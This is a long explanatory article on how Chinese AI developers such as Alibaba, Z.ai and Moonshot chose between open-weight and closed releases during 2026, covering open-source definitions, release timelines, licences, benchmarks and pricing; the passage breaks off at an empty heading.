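# How Chinese AI companies differed on open and closed models after Alibaba's closed releases of April 2026

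## What makes a model open, and which companies are compared

During 2025, most of China's leading AI developers published models that anyone could download and run on their own machines. The leading American companies mostly kept their best models private and sold access to them over the internet. In April 2026 Alibaba, whose Qwen models had served as the base for more new models than any other family, released its strongest new models only as paid services, and some commentators saw the start of a general retreat from open models. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article from that month, grouped Z.ai, ByteDance and Kuaishou with Alibaba. Those four companies had made different choices from one another, and three other developers, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, made different choices again. The words "open" and "closed" don't describe these differences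 well, because each covers several separate decisions.

### Weights and what their holder can do

A language model consists almost entirely of numbers called weights. During training, a program shows the model vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts well how the text continues. The weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, facts or programming. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026).

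Running a model also requires its architecture (the plan for combining the weights with the user's input) and a program that carries out the plan. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts the weights, architecture and program as parts of a model. The weights are the expensive part because only training produces them, so a developer that wants to keep a model to itself withholds them.

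Open weights are weights that the public can download, whatever the licence allows. A closed or proprietary model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. People use it through the developer's app or through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. A casual user may not notice the difference, but it may matter a good deal to a business, because whoever holds the weights can do several things that an API customer cannot.

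One benefit of an open model is that a company can run it on its own servers, so confidential material never leaves them. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, calls this crucial for users with strict privacy requirements.

Open weights also allow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on one's own material. Some developers offer limited fine-tuning to API customers but keep the altered weights. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model keeps the result, subject to the licence. The American legal software company Harvey built its model Tenet this way from Kimi K3. According to *中 오픈웨이트 모델, 글로벌 AI 핵심 기술로 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report from China's state news agency Xinhua, Tenet completed about twice as many full legal assignments as the original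 K3 and kept most of K3's general legal knowledge. The coding company Cursor likewise built its Composer 2 from an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5.

The holder can also sell access to the model, if the licence permits. Companies that run another developer's open weights and charge for access are called third-party hosts, and they matter most when the developer is short of computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because demand had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that he expected large American hosting platforms to offer K3 once its weights were released, which would let the model run on computing capacity that other firms had already paid for.

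Finally, people who download a model's weights can keep using them even if the developer stops publishing new versions, whereas API customers lose access if the developer stops selling to them. ChinaTalk mentions that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, cut off usage in China that it valued at several hundred million dollars in revenue.

All this requires hardware that can run the model. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which must fit in the fast memory of the machines that run it. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. Most people therefore still rent access to very large open models, but open weights let them choose which provider to rent from.

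### Why open weights are not yet open source

In software, "open source" has had a fairly settled meaning for decades. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) sets ten conditions, one of which is access to the source code, the human-written text of a program. The licence also may not stop anyone from selling the software as part of a larger collection, discriminate against persons or groups, or exclude a field of use, such as business. A program that companies are forbidden to use is therefore not open source, even if everyone can read its code.

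Models fit this scheme badly because nobody writes the weights by hand. The Open Source Initiative therefore drew up a separate definition for AI. It asks for the same four freedoms as in software: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms practicable, a developer has to release three things:

- the parameters, which include the weights;
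- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last two requirements still apply if a developer calls its release "open source weights", because the definition holds weights to the same requirements as whole systems. Weights alone do not meet the definition, even under the most permissive licence. Outsiders can use them to adapt and deploy a model, as the Open Source Initiative acknowledges in an article, but not to reproduce its training or check what went into it.

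Some critics consider the definition too loose. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, called it terrible because a developer can meet it while keeping training data secret. He considers the data the source code, since they program the model. The Open Source Initiative replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need to go back to the data, and that privacy and copyright law often forbid sharing them. It adds that requiring all the data would exclude medical AI, for instance, and limit open source to a tiny niche. The dispute matters little for the companies compared here, because a developer that publishes weights but says little about its data meets neither standard.

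Few newspapers distinguish open source from open weights. People's Daily Online tells its readers that "open source", for AI models, mainly means open weights, and much of the Western press uses the term the same way. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected to mixing the two terms when Krywko asked about it. He worried that an organisation that adopts a model of unknown history cannot fully examine what is in it.

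In its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Brussels-based policy group OpenForum Europe insists that open source is binary and that talk of degrees would blur the test. That is a reasonable way to protect the term, but it is less useful for comparing companies, because it puts a developer that gives away its best model in the same category as one that publishes a small model for non-commercial use.

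### Five questions to ask of a release

A finer comparison needs separate answers to separate questions.

1. Did the developer publish the weights? If not, the model is closed, even when the developer's app is free.
2. Is this the flagship, the most capable model the company offers at the time, or a lesser one? Selling the flagship only as a service while publishing the weights of smaller models is tiered release. OpenAI and Google do this too.
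3. What does the licence allow? Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use the weights commercially with few conditions. A restricted licence lets people download the weights but limits who may use them, for what, where, or above what revenue. The early example is Meta's LLaMa of 2023: Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, recalls that the Open Source Initiative refused it the name "open source" over limits on commercial reuse. MiniMax later drew similar complaints.
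4. How long after the paid launch did the weights come? A developer that sells a model as a service first and publishes the weights weeks or months later practises delayed release. The gap can be short. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and, as Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) records, published the weights on the 27th.
5. Is the published version the same as the hosted one? A developer can publish an earlier version, or one that accepts shorter documents, and keep the improvements for paying customers.

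Suppose two companies, North and South, each announce an "open" model on 1 June. North publishes its flagship on the day the paid service starts, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. The download is the same model that the service runs. South publishes a small model, well below its flagship, that it has been selling since February. Its licence forbids commercial use without written permission, and the download lacks the long-document mode that subscribers get. The two releases are the same on the first question and differ on the other four.

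Users need different things from an open model. A hospital that wants to keep patient records in-house may be satisfied with a small one, while a third-party host cares most about the licence.

### The seven companies

Three of the seven are large internet groups with other sources of income. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a cloud business that rents out computers, and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It funds Qwen itself and can recover some of the cost when people who use Qwen rent its computers. ByteDance, the unlisted company behind TikTok, earns most of its income from advertising. Its chatbot Doubao passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, and it also sells a video generator, Seedance. Kuaishou, which is listed in Hong Kong, runs a short-video app and makes a rival generator, Kling. Kling has since attracted outside money. *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling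 AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) lists technology companies, state investment vehicles and entertainment firms among the backers. By October Kling had chosen banks for its own listing, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI reportedly picks banks for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups that went public in Hong Kong before Alibaba's April releases. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, sells access to its GLM language models. MiniMax sells language models as well as video and chat apps for consumers. Both had Gulf investors before they listed, though ChinaTalk puts their combined Gulf investment at only about $100 million. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times in April 2026, thought the listings had increased the pressure on both companies to satisfy shareholders. By September, Z.ai had a market value of $66 billion, according to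 China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

DeepSeek sells cheap API access to its models and is not publicly listed. In April 2026 it had no outside investors. That June it raised its first outside money, in a round of more than $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the main backers. By late November DeepSeek had raised a second round, which The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts at nearly $16 billion. The investors in that round included the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, according to company records examined in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

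Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, sells subscriptions and API access to its Kimi models. It is still private. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, gives early 2027 as the likely date of a Hong Kong listing. Moonshot's investors include Tencent and Alibaba, so Alibaba has a stake in one of Qwen's strongest open competitors.

### How publishing weights became usual in China

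Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models with LLaMa in 2023, and Alibaba was building its Qwen family well before open-weight releases became widespread in China. Other Chinese developers also published models in those years. According to ChinaTalk, these models were weaker than the best American ones and varied in how open they were, but they won users abroad.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. It came far closer to the leading American models than most people had expected, and anyone could download it. Other start-ups saw from the attention it received that an open release could help a company attract investors and staff. Webster adds a more mundane reason for releasing models openly. Advanced chips are scarce, so a Chinese start-up struggles to serve many users while it trains its next model.

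The other companies moved towards open models within months. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), a review by Hugging Face, whose website hosts most open models, describes what each developer did. Moonshot published Kimi K2, Z.ai published GLM-4.5 and MiniMax published M2. Baidu, whose chief executive had publicly disparaged open source, released the Ernie 4.5 series. Tencent stepped up its open releases from May, mostly with models for images, video and 3D. The food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi also began to train and publish models. Alibaba gained the most from open publishing. By the middle of 2025, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Meta's Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek's models. At the end of the year, Z.ai and MiniMax each published their most advanced open model so far, then announced plans to list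 on a stock exchange.

ByteDance mostly kept its models closed, including the main ones behind its products. But Hugging Face lists several open releases from the company, among them UI-TARS-1.5, which interprets what is on a screen, and Seed-Coder, a model for programming. Thorbecke's statement in the Taipei Times that ByteDance had always kept its models closed is therefore slightly too strong. Kuaishou also sold Kling 3.0 as a closed model. ChinaTalk notes that Tencent's flagship language models and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 were available only as services, although Baidu had published older generations. Alibaba therefore joined several of its largest domestic rivals when it began to withhold its best models in April 2026.

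## Alibaba's closed flagships and open smaller models

For most of 2025 and 2026, Alibaba charged for its flagship model and released smaller models openly. A small model runs on an office server or a good laptop, so developers can try it, adapt it and share the result. Customers who need a more capable model can pay Alibaba to use the flagship. Hwang, summarising a South China Morning Post report for the Korean news site DigitalToday, attributes Qwen's growth largely to the many small models that developers anywhere could download and use.

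The models' names roughly indicate their tiers. Max, Plus and Flash are mostly names of paid services, with Max the most capable. Downloadable models usually have their size in the name instead. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are used for each token (a word or part of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computing by dividing many of its weights into separate groups and passing each token through only a few of them. A dense model such as Qwen3.6-27B uses all its weights for every token.

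Alibaba can release a model's weights under one name and sell access to the model under another. Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, as an online service called qwen3.6-flash. The research group Epoch AI classes the earlier version of that service as closed in its database entry *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, although Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B a day earlier. The label is defensible because a hosted service may include extras that the download lacks, but a simple count of Alibaba's closed products would overstate how closed the company was.

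Most of the dates for open models in the following table come from the release list that Alibaba's model team, Qwen, keeps on GitHub.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | open |
| 24 February | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.5-27B | open |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B | open |
| around 1 April | Wan2.7-Image | closed |
| 30 March | Qwen3.5-Omni | closed |
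| 2 April | Qwen3.6-Plus | closed |
| early April | Wan2.7-Video | not on Hugging Face by 9 April |
| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open |
| 20 April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | closed |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | open |
| between April and August | Qwen3.7-Max | closed |
| 3 August (service), 12 August (weights) | Qwen3.8-Max | open, with fewer features |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | open |
| 26 August | Qwen3.8-Flash | open |
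| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | closed |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | open |

### Three closed models around 1 April

The three releases that alarmed commentators came within a few days. Wan2.7-Image generates and edits pictures. Qwen3.5-Omni takes in text, pictures, sound and video. Qwen3.6-Plus is mainly for programming. It can break a task into steps, then write, test and correct the code, and it can take in up to a million tokens at once. In *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, a Bloomberg report from the day Qwen3.6-Plus appeared, Ding (2026) counted three proprietary models in three days and explained them by Alibaba's wish to earn more from AI.

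Reporters disagreed about which of the three was the flagship. Chang, in *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, called Qwen3.5-Omni the flagship, and Alibaba reported that it had achieved the best results yet on 215 tests. Others paid more attention to Qwen3.6-Plus. Neither was a Max model, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.6-Max on 20 April, so Qwen3.6-Plus was the top model in its series for less than three weeks.

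Ding reports that Alibaba stressed it would continue to release open models. Chang writes that the company had not abandoned open source entirely and planned further versions, including smaller open models. Alibaba could keep that promise and still keep every later flagship closed.

Alibaba Cloud said it kept Qwen3.5-Omni closed because Hugging Face download figures showed that developers were less interested in the Omni series than in other Qwen models, Hwang reports. This is a little surprising, because the previous version, Qwen3-Omni, rose to the top of the site's list of trending models after Alibaba published it in September 2025, as Jiang reports in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Omni tops Hugging Face AI ranking as Chinese open systems flourish*. The two statements may both be true, since a trending list reflects short-term attention, and a model can attract a lot of attention in one week without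 many people building on it afterwards.

Low demand may explain why Alibaba saw little to gain from publishing Omni, but it doesn't explain what the company would have lost. It also doesn't apply to Qwen3.6-Plus, since programming is one of the things developers most want an open model for.

Chujie Zheng, a researcher on the Qwen team, wrote on X that building a flagship with the best possible performance always came first, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly important or urgent. The post gave developers who read it in early April some reason to doubt that the promised open models would arrive soon.

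### The open models two weeks later

Alibaba published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 16 April. CnTechPost's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding* confirms that it was the first open-weight model in the Qwen3.6 series. The series had been entirely closed for its first two weeks. At least one account dates the release to 2 April, the day Qwen3.6-Plus came out, which wrongly suggests that Alibaba launched the open and closed models together.

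When it announced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Alibaba Cloud said the model matched dense models of similar size, such as Google's Gemma 31B, in programming, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests that combine pictures and language. It also committed to adding more open models to the Qwen3.6 series, and released Qwen3.6-27B within a week, on 22 April. The Qwen team titled the launch article *Flagship-Level Coding in a 27B Dense Model*. The comparison with a flagship suggests that Alibaba had not lost interest in its open models.

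Alibaba released a closed preview of Qwen3.6-Max between the releases of these two downloadable models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article in The Batch, a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus had closed weights, while anyone could download the less capable 27B and 35B models.

Alibaba's image and video models did not follow this pattern. Wan2.7-Video, released in early April, is a set of four models that generate video from text, an image or reference material, or edit existing video. It ranked first for video-to-video on Design Arena, a site where users vote on AI-made designs. Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, noted on 9 April that newer Wan video models and Qwen image models were appearing on Civitai, a commercial platform, but not on Hugging Face. At that point Alibaba had no open lower tier for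 the new visual models, so talk of a retreat from open models was more accurate for them than for its language models.

### How much April changed

Alibaba had kept some Qwen models closed before the spring releases. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a later article in The Batch, dates the Max line to January 2025 and says that Alibaba had offered its models only through the API and the Qwen chat app ever since. The best-known example is Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, which was Alibaba's first model with more than a trillion weights. The Decoder, a news site, reported at the time that the model was not open source and was available through Alibaba's chat site and API. Some coverage wrongly treated the spring releases as the first time Alibaba had withheld a Qwen model. Virtual Uncle's blog post *Alibaba Just Killed the Thing That Made Qwen Matter*, for example, contrasts Qwen3.5-Omni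 with "every Qwen model before it", all of them supposedly open.

By April 2026, Alibaba had been withholding its largest models for well over a year. Few people had minded, because it had kept publishing smaller ones.

Alibaba's releases did change in the spring, though. In the Omni series, for example, a closed model succeeded an open one. OODA Loop's *Alibaba’s New Multimodal AI Model is Not Open-Source* bases its case for a possible change of strategy on this comparison, which is sound because the two models do the same job.

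The other sign is the size of the open models. In February Alibaba had published Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion weights. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, also from The Batch, counts it among eight open models in the Qwen3.5 series and calls them Alibaba's latest flagships. The largest open model in the Qwen3.6 series had 35 billion weights, less than a tenth as many. The Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights had no open successor in Qwen3.6 either. Alibaba had therefore kept its open and closed tiers, but the open tier now stopped at a much smaller size. This made little difference to laptop users, but third-party hosts and companies that wanted to run a highly capable model on their own servers lost a good deal.

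"Turn" is fair for the Omni series and the largest open language models, but too strong if it means that Alibaba gave away its best models until April. A reader commented on ChinaTalk's article about closed Chinese models that April was the first blip in a long, slow transition towards a mixture of open and closed models. Thorbecke, in the Taipei Times, likewise thought that Alibaba's retreat looked like a turning point for China's AI companies but that the shift would probably be gradual. The reader's comment fits Alibaba's April releases better than the article's headline does, although Alibaba had been mixing open and closed models for longer than either implied.

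Several people also linked the closed releases to staff changes. Leading members of the Qwen team had left in March 2026, and Alibaba regrouped its AI teams in a unit called Alibaba Token Hub, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6-Plus AI Model With Enhanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). The Batch's article on Qwen3.7-Max treats the turnover and the closed models as signs that Alibaba wanted its best models to make money. The order of events makes this plausible, but the departures can explain only a small part of Alibaba's decisions. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed half a year before the departures, and it published a flagship in August, months after them. At most, the change of leadership may help explain why the open models of April were so much smaller than those of February.

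### Qwen3.7-Max and sixteen weeks without a new open model

Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was also closed, which strengthened the evidence that the company was turning toward closed models. It was designed for text-only work such as programming and scientific research. The Batch judged it the most capable Chinese language model of its time, based on an index that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests. Alibaba did not disclose how many weights the model had, how it was built or what data it was trained on. The company also started to charge for access to Qwen Code, its command-line programming tool.

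Alibaba had kept Max models closed before, so the absence of smaller open models afterwards is more telling. Qwen's release list has no entries between Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April and the first Qwen3.8 model on 12 August, and its introduction names Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 as the open series. Alibaba thus added nothing to its main series of open language models for sixteen weeks, whereas in February and March it had published eight in about two weeks.

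During this period, Alibaba came closest to what the April headlines had predicted. Tiered release requires new open models from time to time, because an open model loses much of its value once competitors publish better ones. The Batch writes that in Alibaba's absence, the lead in open models passed among Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. In July, Alibaba's release list would have supported the criticism that it was neglecting its open models.

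But people continued to use the models Alibaba had already published. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a company statement that developers had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Alibaba also counted more than 460 open models, up from more than 400 in April, and over 300,000 models that others had built from them. Alibaba added hardly any models to its main series in that time, so the total of 460 probably includes other kinds, such as speech models, and several versions of the same model. The downloads are more informative, because they show that developers evidently kept using the smaller models even though Alibaba's newest flagship was closed for nearly all of those six months.

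### August: the first downloadable Max model

On 3 August Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion weights, 95 billion of them active for each token. The company described it as the most capable Qwen model so far, made it available through the API and said it would release the weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). It released them on 12 August, after a delay of only nine days.

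For the first time, the public could download a Max model. The Qwen team noted this on the release page and called Qwen3.8 the most capable generation of its open models. Two days later it published Qwen3.8-27B. It released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash on 26 August, as Bloomberg reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026). In two weeks, Alibaba had gone from a closed flagship with ageing open models to an open series that ranged from a laptop model to the flagship.

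The timing suggests that Alibaba changed course because of competition from Moonshot. Alibaba first showed Qwen3.8-Max at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, days after Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, and Moonshot published K3's weights a week before Alibaba's announcement. Fortune (2026) presented Qwen3.8-Max as the challenger to K3 and relayed Alibaba's claim of a narrow lead on important tests. Artificial Analysis scored K3 higher, at 60 points to 58. Once customers could download a model at least as good from Moonshot, Alibaba had less to protect by keeping its own weights private, and a closed Qwen3.8-Max would have compared poorly with K3. This is an inference from the dates, and the Qwen team's release page instead gave the wide adoption of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as background. Rivalry with K3 is still the better explanation, because developers had adopted those two series well before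 August, yet Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7-Max closed.

### What the download of Qwen3.8-Max lacked

The model that Alibaba released for download, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, differed slightly from Qwen3.8-Max, the hosted model it sold. In the download's model card, a page that documents what a model can do and how to run it, Qwen describes Qwen3.8-Max as a version of the download with additional features.

| | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max | Downloadable Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
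|---|---|---|
| Input | text, images and video | text only |
| Reasoning before the answer | users can switch it off | always on |
| Context window | 1 million tokens by default | 262,144 tokens by default, extensible to 1,010,000 |
| Tools | Alibaba's built-in tools | users supply their own |

The lack of image input is the most serious difference. Alibaba's announcement says Qwen3.8-Max can rebuild a website from a screenshot, turn a floor plan into a three-dimensional interior and cut raw footage into a finished video. The download alone can't do any of this because it doesn't accept images or video. The loss also affects some programming work. According to The Batch, Alibaba trained the model to look at the results of its code, such as a finished web page, and correct what looks wrong. The Batch also reports that the model learned from text and images together from the start of its training.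 Alibaba therefore had a model that could process images and evidently chose to publish it without that ability.

According to the model card, the downloadable model has a standard context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) of 262,144 tokens, which users can extend to 1,010,000. This contradicts The Batch, which reported that the download does not support the full million tokens. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, gives the command for extending the window. The user changes two settings when starting the model, and the longer window needs more memory. The hosted version offers a million tokens by default.

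It is less clear whether the extended window works as well as the standard one. In the longest test whose length the card gives, a model must find eight separate items in a text of up to 256,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.9, close to the 93.8 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 256,000 tokens is only about a quarter of the extended window. The card also lists all its scores under the name of the hosted product, so a company that plans to use the download for very long documents should test it first.

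Alibaba released the large model under its own licence, which set conditions for big commercial users, but released Qwen3.8-27B with all its features under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The smaller model was thus more open, and it was not much weaker. Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its index, six fewer than Qwen3.8-Max and five more than Qwen3.7-Max, the flagship that Alibaba had sold as a closed service earlier that year. People could now run a higher-scoring model than that flagship on their own computers.

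Despite these limits, Alibaba had meaningfully opened its flagship. A host or a research group could obtain all the language ability of the company's best model, which nobody outside Alibaba had ever been able to do with a Max model. Alibaba reserved vision and some conveniences for its customers. After August, it was clear that Alibaba had not closed its flagships for good in April, but it was too early to conclude that future ones would be open.

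### Qwen4-Max and the return to two tiers

The open flagship remained Alibaba's best model for about three months. On 16 November the company launched Qwen4-Max as a paid service without publishing the weights, after a limited preview from 11 November. Like its predecessor, it has 2.4 trillion weights, accepts text, images and video, and takes up to a million tokens. Alibaba said the new model used fewer tokens for the same work, and that the average cost of a task on an internal test of office tasks fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

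*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) says that the model stays closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. This goes too far in the opposite direction from the April reports, which said Alibaba was closing a flagship for the first time. Of the earlier Max models, only Qwen3.8-Max had downloadable weights, and only for a reduced version. Qwen3.5-397B is another open flagship if it counts as the flagship of February. Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max were all closed, so Alibaba returned to its usual practice with Qwen4-Max.

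It is harder to say why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max after opening Qwen3.8-Max. Competition from open models cannot by itself explain both decisions, because Moonshot's K3 was still available for download in November. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that might have improved the model's skill at cyberattacks and added safety training on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but these measures would, if anything, have made publishing the model safer. New export rules had appeared in October, but their timing alone does not show that they influenced Alibaba. Pricing does not explain the decisions either, since the price per million input tokens fell with each release, from $2.50 for the closed Qwen3.7-Max to $2.00 for the open Qwen3.8-Max and $1.50 for the closed Qwen4-Max.

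Alibaba's wording makes it unlikely that Qwen4-Max will be another delayed release like its predecessor. In August, the company had announced the flagship's weights together with the service. In November, it promised only that smaller versions would be available soon, according to Bloomberg's report in Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). According to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, Alibaba would release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models as open source, one after another. The company could still change its mind about the largest model, as it did in the summer, but it had not committed to opening it.

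### The first open Qwen4 model

Alibaba published the first of the promised models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, eighteen days after Qwen4-Max. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), it accepts text, images and video and has a context window of more than a million tokens without any extension. Qwen's download page gives the licence as Apache 2.0. The download includes all the features that Alibaba left out of the large one in August.

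*35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the model needs only 18 gigabytes of memory when compressed by rounding each weight to three bits, and that a small desktop computer such as a Mac mini with 24 gigabytes can run it. Many developers had been hoping for a successor to the popular Qwen3.8-27B and got a mixture-of-experts model instead. Artificial Analysis nevertheless ranked it above every other model with fewer than 150 billion weights.

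On DeepSWE 1.1, a test of software engineering, the closed Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and the open Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 61.8. The 13.9-point gap is a rough estimate of how much Alibaba withholds when it publishes only the lower tier. Qwen3.8-Max had scored 56.6 in August, so the small open model of December surpassed the flagship of four months earlier on this test, with about one seventieth as many weights. The test settings may have differed somewhat.

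The small model did less well on other tests. On FrontierCode, another software test, it scored 16.1 points, against 27.1 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model of the previous series with more than 100 billion weights, and it also did worse on difficult science questions. Users of Alibaba's open models are perhaps a few months behind its paying customers in routine programming, and further behind in the hardest work, for which companies are most likely to pay for a flagship.

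Alibaba published neither the training data nor the training code of Qwen4-35B-A3B, as with its earlier downloadable models. Faisal (2026) notes this in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* and reports that the Qwen team has more open models on the way. Their size will matter more than their number, since the Qwen3.6 series stopped at 35 billion weights and the open Qwen4 series has so far done the same. If Alibaba publishes a Qwen4 model with one or several hundred billion weights, it will have moved the line between its open and closed models back to about where it was in February.

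## Z.ai's closed variants and delayed weights

ChinaTalk wrote in April 2026 that Alibaba and Z.ai were both "pushing closed frontier models". Its only evidence on Z.ai was GLM-5-Turbo, which was not the company's flagship.

### An open flagship and a closed variant

Z.ai released its flagship model, GLM-5, under the MIT licence. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware, dates both the launch and the model's download page to 11 February 2026, so the weights were public from the start. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and uses 40 billion of them for each token. At launch, it had the best score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Batch's *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

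Z.ai followed with GLM-5-Turbo on 15 March, without releasing its weights. Z.ai tuned the model for agents, programs that let a model work through a long task on its own and call other software. It mainly targeted OpenClaw, a popular framework for running agents. According to VentureBeat, Z.ai advertised that the model was better at breaking down complicated instructions, using tools and keeping scheduled tasks going.

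Some figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, support the advertising. Turbo's tool calls failed 0.67% of the time, compared with 2.33% to 6.41% for GLM-5, depending on the host. Some of that gap may come from the hosts' set-ups, since several companies ran GLM-5 and only Z.ai ran Turbo. Turbo users also couldn't switch to a faster host. Z.ai produced 48 tokens a second, while the fastest GLM-5 host produced 70, though Turbo still finished whole requests a little sooner.

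At launch, Turbo cost $0.96 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens on OpenRouter. GLM-5 cost $1.00 and $3.20, so Z.ai was not yet charging extra for the closed model. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* shows that by 7 April the price of Turbo had risen to $1.20 and $4.00, which was 20% more than GLM-5 for input and 25% more for output.

A post on the product-launch site Product Hunt described Turbo as experimental and "currently closed-source", and repeated Z.ai's statement that Turbo's capabilities and findings would go into the next open release. VentureBeat pointed out that Z.ai had promised to share what it learned from Turbo but had not clearly promised to publish Turbo itself, although "currently" might suggest that the weights would follow.

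Closing a variant is a much smaller step than closing a flagship. After 15 March, developers could still download GLM-5, Z.ai's most capable general model, and train it further for agent work, but they couldn't download the version Z.ai had trained for that purpose. If Z.ai had closed GLM-5 instead, they would have had to use an older model for everything.

One reasonable objection is that a company could keep its best-selling variants closed while publishing a flagship that few customers wanted. Many developers expected agents to bring in the most revenue, and VentureBeat saw signs that companies were using open models to reach more users and closed ones to make money. Whether this amounts to a retreat depends on how long the closed variant stays ahead of the open models, and Turbo probably didn't stay ahead for long.

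### GLM-5.1 and delayed release

GLM-5.1 is a clear case of delayed release, since Z.ai later published the weights of the same model it had been selling. Z.ai put the model on sale on 27 March with two lines in its release notes, according to Sharma's *GLM 5.1* (2026). It released the weights under the MIT licence eleven days later, on 7 April. Moonshot later took a similar ten days with Kimi K3, and Alibaba took nine with Qwen3.8-Max.

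The model Z.ai published was a flagship, designed to work on one task for up to eight hours. By Z.ai's own measurements, it scored 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models fix real software problems. It beat two of the best closed American models, GPT-5.4 (57.7) and Claude Opus 4.6 (57.3).

GLM-5.1 was also the "next open release" that was supposed to include Turbo's findings. Its strength in long tasks with thousands of tool calls fits that promise, although outsiders can't tell how much of that strength came from Turbo. Z.ai charged $1.40 and $4.40 per million tokens for the open GLM-5.1, more than for the closed Turbo. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reports the release and the price rise together.

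ChinaTalk's article described Z.ai as a company that pushed closed frontier models. The article must have appeared within days of Z.ai openly releasing the weights of GLM-5.1, its newest flagship, because it refers to Qwen3.6-Plus, released on 2 April, as a launch of the previous week.

### What early April looked like

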